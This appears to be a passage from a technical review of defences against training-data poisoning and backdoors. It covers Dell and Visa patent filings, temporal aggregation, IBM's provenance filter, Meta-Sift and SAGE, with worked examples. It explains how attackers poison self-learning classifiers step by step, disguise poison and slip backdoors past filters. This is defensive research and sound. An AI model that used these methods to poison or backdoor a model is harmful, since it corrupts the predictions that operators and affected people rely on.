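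Checking confidence separately from deviation can put customers in the wrong order. Suppose one customer has a deviation of 800 requests a second and a confidence score of 0.6, and another has a deviation of 250 and a score of 0.9. The vendor helps only the second. If the scores are roughly the probabilities that the shortfalls are real, the first customer has the larger expected shortfall, 480 requests a second against 225. A vendor could measure the first customer's traffic for another week before closing the case, but the claimed test treats low confidence as a reason not to add hardware.

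Customers who pass both checks may get a third configuration instead of the one they should have had at the start. The vendor works it out by weighing the shortfall against the price of new components and the improvement they would bring. Suppose a customer has three servers, a replacement prediction would call for five, and each server costs $10,000. A fourth server would prevent an estimated $30,000 in lost business, but a fifth would prevent only $4,000 because traffic seldom exceeds 1,600 requests a second. The vendor therefore ships and installs only one more server.

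The claims cover only adding components. If the poison had inflated the prediction and the customer had bought eight servers, the customer would need a return or refund, which the claims don't provide for. They also don't address the business the customer lost while the three servers were overloaded. None of the 20 claims requires the vendor to explain the added server to the customer.

### One version for the whole of a process

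Correcting predictions one at a time can create a new problem when a user needs to compare them. Suppose a bank has 10,000 applicants and money for 1,000 loans. It scores 2,000 applicants a day for five days, then lends to those with the highest scores. If the scoring service updates its model every night, different versions of the model score Monday's and Friday's applicants.

Application 18/459,109, which Dell also filed on 31 August 2023, describes how to prevent this. According to the examiner's summary in Prosecution Insights' *Managing Evolving Artificial Intelligence Models*, the operator identifies a user who is about to carry out a process that relies on the model's predictions, and supplies predictions from a single version until the process is complete. The operator can either suspend updates to the newest version until the process has had time to finish, or keep answering the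 bank's requests with the version that answered its first one, even after a newer version is available. The second method is probably better for a service with many customers, since pausing updates for one bank would leave everyone else with an ageing model.

This conflicts with the rest of Dell's work if the chosen version turns out to be poisoned. The examiner's summary of the claims contains no exception for that case. For example, the operator might discover the poison on Wednesday evening, after the bank has scored 6,000 applicants.

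If the bank finishes the week with the poisoned version, all 10,000 scores come from one model, but comparing them is still unfair if an attacker used targeted poisoning to raise the scores of only certain applicants. Keeping the poisoned version in use also adds two days to the exposure window.

If the bank switches to a clean model on Thursday, the last 4,000 scores are sound but may not be on the same scale as the first 6,000. Suppose the clean model's scores are 8 points lower on average. An applicant who would have scored 645 on Wednesday could get 637 on Thursday and lose a loan to someone who applied a day earlier.

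The bank can avoid both problems by rescoring the first 6,000 with the clean model and using that model for the rest of the week. At 200 predictions a second, rescoring takes 30 seconds, but the bank must have stored the inputs. Rescoring is the best choice here because the bank doesn't lend until Friday, so it hasn't yet acted on the early scores. A bank that paid out loans every evening would have to decide what to do about borrowers who no longer qualify under their new scores.

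The difference threshold also distorts a ranking like this. Suppose the operator recomputes all the early scores but again corrects only those that move by more than 20 points. One applicant's score moves 12 points, from 650 to 662, so the applicant keeps the old score of 650. Another's moves 21 points, from 640 to 661, so that applicant gets the new score. The second applicant now ranks 11 points above the first, although the first has the higher score under the clean model. When users rank people against each other, the operator should replace all the scores or none of them.

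### The patent office's objections

Of these four filings, only the hardware patent has been granted. The table gives the latest recorded position of each.

| Filing | Subject | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18/147,756 | Difference threshold | Pending and unpatented on 16 March 2026 |
| 18/459,133 | Comparison of two users | Non-final rejection on 16 March 2026; interview request on 26 May 2026 |
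| US 12,626,160 | Additional hardware | Granted on 12 May 2026 |
| 18/459,109 | One version per process | Non-final rejection on 23 March 2026 |

The examiner has rejected 18/459,133 three times, in April 2025, August 2025 and March 2026. In the latest decision, the examiner treats the claims as an abstract idea on the grounds that a person could perform every step mentally or by hand, including phoning the user or deciding to do nothing. The hardware patent ends with someone adding a physical component, which is harder to describe as a mental process.

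The examiner also finds the main claim unclear because it doesn't specify whom the impact falls on. The omission matters because a wrongly refused loan may lose the applicant a home, while the bank loses only some interest. Two of the narrower claims refer to the impact on the users of the predictions, which in the loan example would be the banks. An operator following those claims could therefore find a small impact on the bank and leave uncorrected a prediction that seriously harms the applicant.

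Another objection is that the claims overlap too much with those of application 18/147,756. It is provisional because neither application has become a patent. According to Prosecution Insights, Dell could overcome it by filing a terminal disclaimer, which would give up any extra term that the later of the two patents would bring.

Finally, the examiner considers the invention an obvious combination of earlier ones. In an application by Rafferty and colleagues, a person's own device checks an AI decision against those made about similar people, and the person may receive compensation if the decision was wrong. An application by Mueck and colleagues describes detecting bias in an AI system and then retraining or stopping it. The examiner uses it to cover the part of the invention where the operator doesn't inform the affected people, because the cited passage doesn't mention informing them.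 This is weak support, since a description of how to repair a system can omit the notice to users without ruling it out.

The rejection of 18/459,109 is simpler. The examiner finds all 20 claims in a single earlier application by Yarabolu and colleagues, on preventing data poisoning and model drift. Dell seems to have a reasonable answer. As the examiner describes it, Yarabolu's system detects tampering by mixing trusted data with actual data and checking the result before analysis continues. That doesn't seem to include keeping one customer on an old version of a model after a newer one is ready.

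## Older models kept in reserve: Visa's model cache and temporal aggregation

In Dell's design, the operator returns to an old model after somebody has discovered the poisoning. Old models can also help to detect poisoning, because the predictions of a model from before the attack tend to differ from the poisoned model's on the inputs the attacker targets. Two defences, one described in a Visa patent application and the other called temporal aggregation, keep several old models ready for use. Both address data poisoning in the strict sense, and both are weakened by old models becoming less accurate as the world changes.

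### A model that trains on its own labels

*Model Shift Prevention Through Machine Learning* (Gaddam, Jermakyan and Joglekar, 2021) describes the Visa design. It is US application 2021/0209512, and the applicant is Visa International Service Association. Visa is also the assignee of a later patent by the same three inventors, *Real-time entity anomaly detection* (2025).

The application is mainly about self-learning models. Such a model classifies new inputs, adds them to its training data under the labels it has just given them, and retrains. This saves the cost of expert labelling and lets the model adapt to changes in its inputs. Malware researchers use the same idea. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) mentions MORPH, which keeps a malware detector up to date with pseudo-labels, labels that a model produces itself.

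The flaw is that the model can't detect its own mistakes. Gaddam and colleagues give the example of a social network that uses a classifier to block fake news. A propagandist takes a genuine article, changes a few names and dates, and submits it. The classifier labels the article as real and trains on it, which makes it slightly more likely to accept false articles, so the next one can contain more falsehoods.

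Suppose a simplified, hypothetical classifier counts the false statements in an article and sets its boundary halfway between the highest count among articles labelled real and the lowest count among those labelled fake. At first these counts are 2 and 10, so the boundary is 6.

| Submitted article | False statements | Boundary at the time | Label | Boundary after retraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
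| First | 5 | 6 | Real | 7.5 |
| Second | 7 | 7.5 | Real | 8.5 |
| Third | 8 | 8.5 | Real | 9 |

The original classifier would have rejected the second and third articles. The application's own illustration is a support vector machine. It uses more features but works in much the same way, since it places its boundary as far as possible from the examples on both sides.

### Counting disagreements with earlier models

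Visa's system stores time-stamped earlier versions of the model in a model cache. To check a batch of recent inputs, it samples some of these versions. Gaddam and colleagues suggest, for example, picking 10 at random from 100 models made over a year, or one at random from each month. The sampled models classify the batch again, and the system combines their answers, for instance by majority vote. It then counts the items on which the majority's answer differs from the current model's.

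In the following invented example, three earlier models and the current one classify ten articles. A 1 means fake and a 0 means real.

| Article | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January model | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| February model | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| March model | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
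| Majority | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Current model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Disagreement | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The count is 3, so if the threshold is 2, the system treats the batch as the work of a malicious source. It can then revoke the source's access key or block its address. It also retrains the current model on the batch, this time with labels from the earlier models.

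Relabelling one batch may not undo the damage. Suppose the system catches the propagandist at the third article and relabels it as fake. The second article, with 7 false statements, is still labelled real in the training data, so the boundary only falls to 7.5. It returns to 6 once the system relabels the second article too. An operator should therefore recheck everything the source has sent. The majority's answers could serve as replacement predictions, but no step in the application sends them to anyone. If the network has already published articles 2, 6 and 9, they stay up unless someone else removes them.

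The application also describes a first test that takes less computation. It measures how far a single round of retraining has moved the model, using a measure such as the distance between the centres of the real and fake groups. In one version of the claims, the system consults the earlier models only if this movement is unusually large. That seems a poor choice against a patient attacker, who can keep every step within the normal range. Comparison with older models can reveal the combined effect of many small steps, so it would be safer to consult them on a regular schedule.

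Disagreement between models doesn't show which one is right. Gaddam and colleagues acknowledge that some change in a model is desirable, since news in an election year differs from the news before it. A current model that has correctly learned about the election will also disagree with its predecessors, and retraining it on their labels would undo that learning. False alarms could also be frequent. One suggested threshold is the 95th percentile of the disagreement score. If that percentile comes from ordinary batches, about one in twenty of them will exceed it, and a service that ran this test every hour, with no other check, would wrongly suspect a source about 1.2 times a day. As an optional safeguard, the system can check whether earlier inputs from the same source also shifted the model.

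Fraud-scoring companies also compare old and new models to catch accidental shifts in scores at launch. *Systems and methods detecting and mitigating anomalous shifts* (Burnim, Dadok and colleagues, 2019), a Sift Science patent, describes comparing the scores of the model in service with those of its successor. Sift's *Does Your Model Launch Have a SafetyNet?* describes such a check and notes that a sudden rise in blocked traffic may mean that the new model catches more fraud or that it blocks more good customers. A check on the overall distribution of scores would probably miss a targeted attack, which changes too few of them. Visa's item-by-item count is more likely to catch one, provided that the attacker's inputs are in the batch.

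Other designs inspect data before the model trains on them. *System And Methods To Mitigate Poisoning Attacks Within Machine Learning Systems* (Kursun, 2020), a Bank of America application, uses a group of models to rate how likely it is that someone injected each record. According to Prosecution Insights, the trusted-data check in the Yarabolu application (US 2024/0273184), which an examiner cited against Dell, looks for changes in how the data cluster.

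### Votes from different months

A majority vote among old models is only useful if most of them predate the attack. If the operator samples one model from each of the past twelve months and the poisoning began seven months ago, seven of the twelve may be poisoned. Wang and Feizi (2023) derive a mathematical guarantee from this limit in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*.

Most defences against poisoning assume a cap on the number of poisoned records, often 0.1% of the training set or less. Wang and Feizi point out that an attacker who can post on the internet can always post more, but would find it much harder to have started earlier. They therefore give every record a birth date, the time it became available for collection, and assume that the attacker can't set this date directly. The attacker can still choose when to post, or block a genuine record and resubmit it later. Where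 uploaders supply their own dates, the operator can instead use the time it first saw each record.

They measure an attack by two quantities:

earliness = end of data collection − date of first poisoned record + 1

duration = date of last poisoned record − date of first poisoned record + 1

If collection ends in December and the poisoned records date from August to October, the earliness is 12 − 8 + 1 = 5 months and the duration is 10 − 8 + 1 = 3 months, regardless of how many records are poisoned.

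In temporal aggregation, the operator trains a new classifier each month on the data of the last *n* months, and the latest *k* classifiers vote on every input. Suppose *n* is 1 and *k* is 24. An attack with an earliness of 6 months can affect only the six newest classifiers. If 13 of the 18 older ones classify a headline as politics and 5 as world news, politics would win 13 to 11 even if the attacker turned all six new votes to world news. If the older votes were split 11 to 7, world news could win 13 to 11, so the prediction for that headline would not be guaranteed.

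In general, let V be the number of votes for the winning answer among the classifiers too old to be affected, and V′ the number for a rival answer. An attack with an earliness of τ months, where τ is at most *k*, can't make the rival win if

V ≥ V′ + τ

with one more vote needed if the rule for ties favours the rival. With 24 classifiers, the guarantee can never extend beyond 12 months, because after that the attacker may control more than half of the votes.

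For attacks of limited duration, the operator has to check every possible starting month, since the attack may have ended long ago. The length of the training window also matters more, because each month's data go into *n* classifiers, so an attack of τ months can affect τ + *n* − 1 of them. One poisoned month affects one vote if each classifier trains on a single month of data, and twelve if each trains on a year.

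The guarantee is that the attack can't change the answer, but the answer may be wrong even without an attack. The guarantee holds only if each classifier learns from its own months of data alone. If the service labels its own data, a poisoned vote in August can produce wrong labels in November, after the attacker has stopped. Dell's procedure, which starts training each version from the previous one, would also carry the poison forward. The guarantee also doesn't cover poison in any component that all the classifiers share.

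### Certified results on news headlines

Wang and Feizi tested the method on 191,939 HuffPost headlines from February 2012 to December 2017. The task was to predict which of 41 categories each headline belonged to. They used the first 36 of the 71 months only for training, then tested on each later month with models trained on the months before it. This left 91,329 test headlines.

The baseline, a single classifier trained on the latest month, got 54.09% of headlines right. With 24 voters, each trained on one month, the method gave guarantees for a share of headlines that Wang and Feizi call sizable relative to that baseline. The guarantees covered attacks that began up to about 8 to 11 months earlier, or that lasted up to about 6 to 9 months. Ordinary accuracy fell slightly. The experiment didn't include an actual attack, because the guarantees are mathematical and computed from the votes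 on data presumed clean. With a baseline of 54%, it's also unclear how well the method would work in a field such as fraud detection, where even a small loss of accuracy is expensive.

Running the cache can take little computing. The operator trains one new classifier a month, as many services do anyway, and reuses the others. In the experiment, all the classifiers shared a pretrained language model, RoBERTa, which turned each headline into 768 numbers. Each classifier needed only about 31,500 weights of its own, and the shared model processed each headline only once. Without sharing, 24 full models would need about 24 times the computing of one, so a machine that makes 200 predictions a second with one model would make only about eight with all 24.

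The same arithmetic could make repairs faster. Wang and Feizi note that their conditions also apply to data that may already be poisoned, in which case they show how early an attack must have begun to have changed a given prediction. Suppose an operator has logged the 24 votes behind each past prediction and finds that poisoning started five months ago. The operator doesn't need to recheck any prediction that an attack starting then couldn't have changed. For the rest, the operator can remove the affected classifiers' votes and recount. With one month of data per classifier, at least 19 clean classifiers remain, so new predictions need no retraining. This is much faster than rebuilding a model from a snapshot, but those classifiers may all be at least five months old.

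Bena, Anisetti and colleagues (2025), in *Protecting machine learning from poisoning attacks*, note that voting methods with formal guarantees sometimes need more than 1,000 models. A guarantee based on the number of poisoned records requires many models because 100 poisoned records, spread over separate training sets, could spoil 100 models. Temporal aggregation can use just 24 because, if each model trains on a single month of data, the poisoned records in one month spoil only one vote, however many there are.

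Bena and colleagues give up the formal guarantee. They estimate how likely each record is to be poisoned and use these estimates to decide which model trains on it. In their experiments, attackers flipped the labels of some records in two-class problems. The method withstood these attacks better than existing voting methods, even with a moderate number of models, provided the training set was sufficiently robust to begin with.

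### How fast models age

The HuffPost experiment also shows that data can age unevenly across categories. When Wang and Feizi trained a classifier on the latest twelve months instead of the latest one, accuracy on world news fell from 59.00% to 25.56%, although the newest month was still included. Accuracy on travel rose from 52.30% to 62.26%, presumably because travel headlines change slowly and more examples helped. Most HuffPost categories were active in only some of the months, so part of the fall for world news may reflect changes in how editors categorized articles.

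The clearest measurements of staleness come from malware detection, with no poisoning involved. For *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) collected just over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, excluding 2015. They trained four kinds of detector on apps from 2013 and 2014 and tested them on apps from later years. The results for LightGBM, a method based on decision trees, are typical of the four. The F1 score in the table combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that were correct.

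| Test period | F1 score | Malware missed | Harmless apps flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Held-out months of 2013–14 | 97.49 | 1.74% | 2.69% |
| 2016–17 | 59.48 | 50.51% | 1.85% |
| 2018–25 | 47.24 | 64.10% | 1.30% |

The results for the later periods are averages over years that differed widely. Malware was also scarce in some of those years, which lowers F1 even if the detector is no worse. Scarcity doesn't affect the share of malware missed, which rose from under 2% to about half within three years because the old detector failed to recognise new malware. False alarms didn't increase.

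This pattern may help an operator of Visa's system tell whether the models disagree because the older ones are stale or because the current one is poisoned. Stale models will typically pass inputs that the current model flags. An attacker who wants to get something through causes the current model to pass an input that the older ones flag, as in the three disagreements among the ten articles. Visa's system simply counts both kinds of disagreement together, so counting them separately would be useful.

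A clean model will usually be weeks or months old when it takes over, so smaller declines are more relevant. *AsmRAG* (2026) tested a detector built on EMBER, a standard set of features for Windows malware. The detector's F1 score fell from 94.8 on files from June to September 2023 to 90.5 on files from June to December 2024, a drop of roughly a third of a point a month.

Such averages are a rough guide for any particular service. In *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026), accuracy stayed around 98% for four malware families, but for a fifth family it dropped to 60% in the middle of the year, despite regular retraining. No single measure of change in the classifiers reliably predicted the loss. Mishra and Stamp (2025) had more success in *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware*, where they retrained only when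 the clustering of the samples suggested a change and generally came within 1% of the accuracy of regular retraining. If that holds elsewhere, the age of a clean model matters less than whether a major change has occurred since its cutoff.

An operator can also withhold a stale model's low-confidence predictions. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) mentions two systems, Transcend and Transcendent, that do this when the data have changed. The operator could send the withheld cases to a person until a newer clean model is ready.

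### When an older clean model is worth using

Whether to switch depends on how many inputs the attacker is targeting. Suppose the poisoned model errs on 4% of ordinary inputs and 90% of attacked ones, while an older clean model errs on 7% of both. If *p* is the share of inputs under attack, the poisoned model's overall error rate is

0.04(1 − *p*) + 0.90*p* = 0.04 + 0.86*p*

The clean model's error rate is 0.07 whatever the value of *p*. The two error rates are equal when *p* = 0.03 / 0.86, or about 3.5%. Below that share, the poisoned model makes fewer errors.

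But an error on an attacked input may do more harm, since the attacker chose it for a reason. If it costs 20 times as much as an ordinary error, the average costs per prediction are

poisoned model: 0.04(1 − *p*) + 20 × 0.90*p* = 0.04 + 17.96*p*

clean model: 0.07(1 − *p*) + 20 × 0.07*p* = 0.07 + 1.33*p*

These are equal when *p* = 0.03 / 16.63, or about 0.18%. The table below shows both comparisons for 10,000 predictions, with losses measured in units of one ordinary error.

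| Attacked share | Errors, poisoned model | Errors, clean model | Cost, poisoned model | Cost, clean model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 409 | 700 | 580 | 713 |
| 1% | 486 | 700 | 2,196 | 833 |
| 5% | 830 | 700 | 9,380 | 1,365 |

When the attacked share is 1%, an operator who counted only errors would keep the poisoned model, which costs more than twice as much as switching. Cash App's *When to Retrain a Machine Learning Model* applies a similar comparison to ordinary retraining. It forecasts the cost of retraining and the cost of keeping the old model, using records of past performance and a rough estimate of how the two kinds of cost compare.

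The clean model may err more often on attacked inputs than on others, rather than equally often as assumed here. Haque and colleagues found that old detectors failed mainly on malware, and an attacker's inputs may well be of a kind the older model has never seen. If it erred on half of the attacked inputs, the break-even points would rise to about 7% and 0.37%. All these figures also assume that the older model is clean, which depends on whether its training data were safe.

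The attacked share of new predictions can rise, because an attacker who learns that a poisoned model is still in service can send more inputs. A share measured last week is therefore a weak reason to leave the model running. For past predictions the share is fixed, and the operator can choose between the two models' answers case by case. With yes-or-no answers, the models disagree only where exactly one of them is wrong. At an attacked share of 1%, that is at most 1,186 of the 10,000 predictions. These include at least 83 of the poisoned model's 90 errors on attacked inputs, since the clean model errs on only 7 of those inputs. By checking only the disagreements, reviewers can correct most of the damage without replacing the poisoned model's correct answers with the older model's mistakes.

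## Choosing the secure data: IBM's provenance filter and the Meta-Sift tests

Dell's snapshots and temporal aggregation both treat data as secure if they arrived before the attack. An operator who can't date the attack, or who needs the data collected since, must find another way to separate safe data from suspect data. Researchers at IBM have used protected records of where each item came from. Others have tested how well people and programs can pick out clean data by inspection. All these experiments involve data poisoning in the strict sense.

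### What each kind of evidence assumes

A cutoff date excludes any poison, however well hidden, if the operator can tell when the first poisoned record was added and the attacker can't backdate records.

A record of where data came from lets the operator retain later data supplied by honest sources. *Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning in IoT Environments*, by Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, gives the example of a regulator that places sensors around factories and trains a model to learn how each chemical affects air quality. A factory could release a harmful chemical beside its sensors on days when it expects clean air, so that the model fails to connect the chemical with pollution. The factory can change what a sensor measures, but it can't make the reading appear to come from another sensor, because each sensor signs its readings using physical features of its hardware. The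 records go into storage that nobody can alter. The approach assumes that the attacker controls only some of the sources.

Where no such system exists, an account can serve as the record of origin. The IBM group's first paper on the method, *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, 2017), uses card fraud as an example. A fraudster can misreport transactions but can't change which account the card company posts them to. The protection is weaker if the fraudster can easily open hundreds of accounts.

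Inspection doesn't require knowing the data's history, but it relies on poisoned data looking different from clean data to a person or a program. Attackers can design their poison to look clean.

### Testing one source at a time

IBM's filter first groups the untrusted data by a recorded feature, such as the sensor, its firmware version or the customer account. For each group, the operator trains one model on all the untrusted data and another on everything except that group, then tests both on a trusted set. If the model trained without the group does better, the operator permanently drops the group and moves on to the next.

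An older method, Reject on Negative Impact (RONI), makes a similar comparison for single records. If 12 sensors have sent 1,200 records, testing by group requires about 12 models instead of 1,200. Removing all of a source's poisoned records together also makes their harm easier to detect.

Removing an honest group can also improve accuracy slightly by chance. Baracaldo and colleagues therefore added a calibration step, in which the operator measures how much removing groups of known good data changes accuracy. They ran 20 such trials in their experiments and dropped a source only if the improvement exceeded the average change by more than one standard deviation. If the chance changes follow a bell curve, about 16% of honest sources will still exceed that threshold. A higher threshold would keep more honest sources but also more poisoned ones.

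The operator can also group the data by time stamp. With data grouped by week, the filter could help find when an attack began, which would give the operator a cutoff date for a snapshot. The filter would work less well against an attacker who added a little poison every week.

### Results with a trusted set

The first attack used synthetic data with two classes. The attacker switched the label of a legitimate record and moved its features towards the other class. In the later experiments, ten honest devices supplied 1,000 legitimate records and two compromised devices supplied 200 poisoned ones. The filter needed at least 100 trusted records to do better than no filter. With 380 trusted records, the model was nearly as accurate as one trained with all the poisoned records removed.

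The second attack poisoned 20 of 120 training images of handwritten 4s and 0s. With 150 trusted images, the filter removed the poisoned images almost perfectly. But an operator with 150 trusted images could have trained the model on those instead, since they outnumber the whole training set. The filter is more useful when the untrusted data greatly outnumber the trusted data.

The 2017 experiments, which used the synthetic data without the calibration step, show that filtering can also do harm. The table gives the accuracy when each device supplied 50 records; random guessing between the two classes would give 50%.

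| Compromised devices | No filter | Calibrated RONI | IBM's filter | Perfect removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 85.79% | 89.04% | 83.43% | 93.06% |
| 20% | 62.09% | 65.91% | 72.84% | 92.98% |
| 30% | 50.15% | 50.62% | 73.02% | 92.64% |
| 50% | 50.00% | 50.00% | 83.25% | 92.47% |
| 70% | 50.00% | 50.00% | 56.29% | 91.36% |

When only a tenth of the devices were compromised, the model did worse with the filter than without it, probably because the filter dropped honest devices that each held a large share of the good data. Baracaldo and colleagues warn that such false alarms can be very harmful and that operators need to choose group sizes carefully. The filter helped most when the attack was severe, but even then it fell well short of perfect removal.

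These experiments also made detection easier than it might be in practice, because compromised devices sent only poison and honest ones sent none. A real attacker could send both poisoned and clean data from the same device. The attacks also aimed to reduce overall accuracy, which the filter measures. If a sensor's data plants a backdoor, removing that data won't improve accuracy on a trusted set that lacks the trigger, so the filter will keep it. Baracaldo and colleagues suggest choosing the performance measure with the attacker's goals in mind, but an operator may not know them.

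### When no data can be trusted

The second version of the filter needs no trusted set. The operator splits each source's data at random between training and evaluation. When testing a source, the operator removes its data from both parts so the source can't influence its own evaluation.

In a small simulation, Baracaldo and colleagues added poisoned points from one source to 200 legitimate points. When they removed that source from the training data only, its false labels in the evaluation data counted as errors, so accuracy fell from 82% to 78% and the source seemed legitimate. When they also removed it from the evaluation data, accuracy rose from 82% to 93%.

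One poisoned source can still keep the filter from removing another. In another simulation, source A shifted the model's boundary and source B placed falsely labelled points between the shifted boundary and the true one. Removing A moved the boundary back, so the model's predictions no longer matched B's false labels. Measured accuracy fell from 89% to 78%, and the filter would have kept A. The proposed remedy is to retest the cleared sources each time the filter removes another. B still looks harmful when tested, and once it is removed, its points no longer affect the test of A. With 1,000 sources, however, retesting could raise the number of tests from about 1,000 to the order of a million.

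On the handwritten digits, this version improved the model when fewer than 25% of the devices were compromised. At exactly 25%, the later paper's results section reports no improvement, but its discussion of related work states that the method still helps.

### A little poison in the trusted set

The IBM tests that used a trusted set assumed the set contained no poison. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) examined how slight contamination of a supposedly clean set affects five other defences.

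| Defence | Purpose | Poison in the clean set | Result without poison | Result with poison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frequency detector | Find poisoned images | 1 of 100 | 99.95% found | 3.11% found |
| MNTD | Recognise backdoored models | 10 of 1,000 | Score of 99.92 | Score of 62.78 |
| Neural Cleanse | Remove a backdoor | 30 of 1,000 | Attack works 18.83% of the time | 62.67% |
| I-BAU | Remove a backdoor | 8 of 1,000 | Attack works 12.58% of the time | 81.82% |
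| MW-Net | Train despite wrong labels | 20 of 100 | 91.18% accuracy | 81.84% accuracy |

The defences varied widely in how much poison they could tolerate in their clean sets. The frequency detector uses its clean set to learn what an unaltered image looks like, and a single poisoned image among 100 made it far worse than guessing, which would find half the poison. MNTD's score is also 50 for guessing, and 100 for perfect recognition. MW-Net lost about nine points of accuracy, but only after a fifth of its clean set was mislabelled.

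### People and programs as inspectors

Zeng and colleagues next asked whether anyone could select a clean enough set. They recruited 48 professional annotators from three data-labelling companies. Each inspected one set of 1,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten classes such as dogs and ships. In each set, a tenth of the images were poisoned with one of 16 attacks.

The annotators missed 8.33% of the images where only the label was wrong, about 10.8% of those where the attacker had changed both the image and the label, and over 86% of those where the attacker had altered only the image. They also wrongly flagged 9.13% of the clean images.

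Suppose annotators with these average rates inspected 900 clean images and 100 poisoned ones. If the poisoned images had been altered but not mislabeled, the annotators would keep about 818 of the clean images and 86 of the poisoned ones, so the poisoned share would fall only from 10% to 9.5%. If the labels were also wrong, about 11 poisoned images would remain among 829, or 1.3%. A smaller share was enough to disable the frequency detector and I-BAU. CIFAR-10 images measure only 32 by 32 pixels, so larger photographs might be easier to judge.

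Programs did no better overall. Zeng and colleagues tested five automated methods, which ranked images by features such as their distance from their class average or how quickly a model learned them. Each method picked the 100 images it ranked cleanest in each class. Against a backdoor attack called Narcissus, which alters images but not labels, random selection would have given 90 clean images out of 100 in the attacked class, but all 100 images that one method picked from that class were poisoned.

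### How Meta-Sift selects a clean subset

Meta-Sift, the alternative that Zeng and colleagues propose, relies on the fact that a model trained only on clean data will predict poisoned data badly, so it doesn't look for a particular sign of poisoning. Suppose some cat pictures are labelled "dog". A model trained on genuine dogs will make large errors on these pictures, but a model also trained on some of the mislabelled cats will make smaller errors on the other mislabelled cats. Meta-Sift therefore searches for the split of the data where a model trained on one part makes the largest errors on the other.

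Trying every split would be impossible, so each image gets a weight between 0 and 1. Let *zᵢ* be an image with its label, *wᵢ* its weight, and *L*(θ, *zᵢ*) the error that a model with parameters θ makes on it. The model's parameters θ\* are those that minimise the weighted error:

Σ *wᵢ* *L*(θ, *zᵢ*)

The weights are chosen to maximise the error on what the model has largely ignored:

Σ (1 − *wᵢ*) *L*(θ\*, *zᵢ*)

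A small second network sets each image's weight from the model's error on that image. Both networks learn together in two passes through the data, and the weights start high so that most images stay in the training part. Because the result of a single run depends partly on chance, Meta-Sift trains five such pairs. Each pair rates a randomly cropped, rotated, flipped or blurred version of every image. The method averages each image's five weights and selects the highest-rated images in each class.

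In tests with up to twelve attacks on photographs, traffic signs and faces, the 1,000 images that Meta-Sift selected contained no poison. On CIFAR-10, selection took about 500 seconds, and the selected images were free of poison even when 40% of the images in the attacked class were poisoned. At 50%, some poison got through because the method assumes that poison is in the minority, and the selected set contained roughly a quarter to two-thirds as much poison as a random one.

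The selection also stayed clean when attackers who knew the method added noise to disguise their poison. But the noise also cut the success rate of the Narcissus attack from 100% to below 10%, which weakens this evidence.

A set selected this way can make defences that need clean data work again. I-BAU, for example, reduced a standard backdoor's success rate to 10.65% when given images from Meta-Sift, compared with 96.55% when given images picked at random from the poisoned data. But Meta-Sift can reliably select only about 5% of a dataset, and Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that this is too little to train a good model. An operator would therefore have to use the set to check other data. It could perhaps serve as the trusted set for IBM's filter, although neither group tested that combination.

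### From a small clean set to a full training set

More recent work tries to extend a small trusted set to the rest of the data. *Secure Transfer Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) starts by selecting the 1% of images in each class that best keep the same neighbours as they pass through successive layers of a neural network. This selection was entirely clean in 212 of 225 tests. It contained slightly more poison in photographs of house numbers, where stray digits often appear beside the labelled one.

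Zhang and colleagues then enlarge the set in two steps. First they train a model on the untrusted images and on the trusted ones with random wrong labels, which makes it unlearn what clean images look like. They found that the images such a model predicts worst are clean, so they add those until the set covers 10% of the data. Next they train a model on the enlarged set and add more images, at first those that it predicts well, until the set covers 90%. In their main tests, a fifth of one class was poisoned, which is 2% of the whole dataset if there are ten equal classes. A set that stops at 90% must then leave out clean images that make up at least 8% of the dataset.

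Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, use a small set that also contains known poison. By default for CIFAR-10, an expert confirms 20 images as clean, two from each class, and two as poisoned. The program compares every other image with these 22 and removes those that resemble the poisoned images more than the clean ones. This suits an operator who has already discovered an attack and has confirmed examples, such as the spliced pictures in Dell's design. Han and colleagues did not test what happens if the expert mistakes a poisoned image for a clean one.

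The Meta-Sift tests compared several filters on 50,000 images, 500 of them poisoned to make the model misclassify one chosen picture. The table shows the results for one of these attacks, which succeeded in 95% of trials when no filter was used.

| Filter | Poisoned images removed | Clean images removed | Attack success | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAGE | 480 | 417 | 5% | 89.9% |
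| Deep k-NN | 39 | 186 | 10% | 90.1% |
| Meta-Sift | 51 | 949 | 40% | 89.5% |
| EPIC | 60 | 20,115 | 5% | 87.9% |

Meta-Sift did badly here because the researchers used it for a different task, discarding the 1,000 lowest-rated images instead of keeping the 1,000 highest-rated ones. An image near the bottom of the ranking may be poisoned or just unusual. SAGE was less successful against four backdoor attacks, which still worked between 13% and 46% of the time after filtering.

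### What strict selection leaves out

EPIC discarded about 40% of the data, yet its model was only two points less accurate than SAGE's. The loss can be even smaller on a large web collection. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) reports that removing the most suspicious 10% of captioned images barely affected performance on clean data. But these results are averages. If a filter removes most examples of a rare group, the model may fail on that group while its average accuracy hardly changes.

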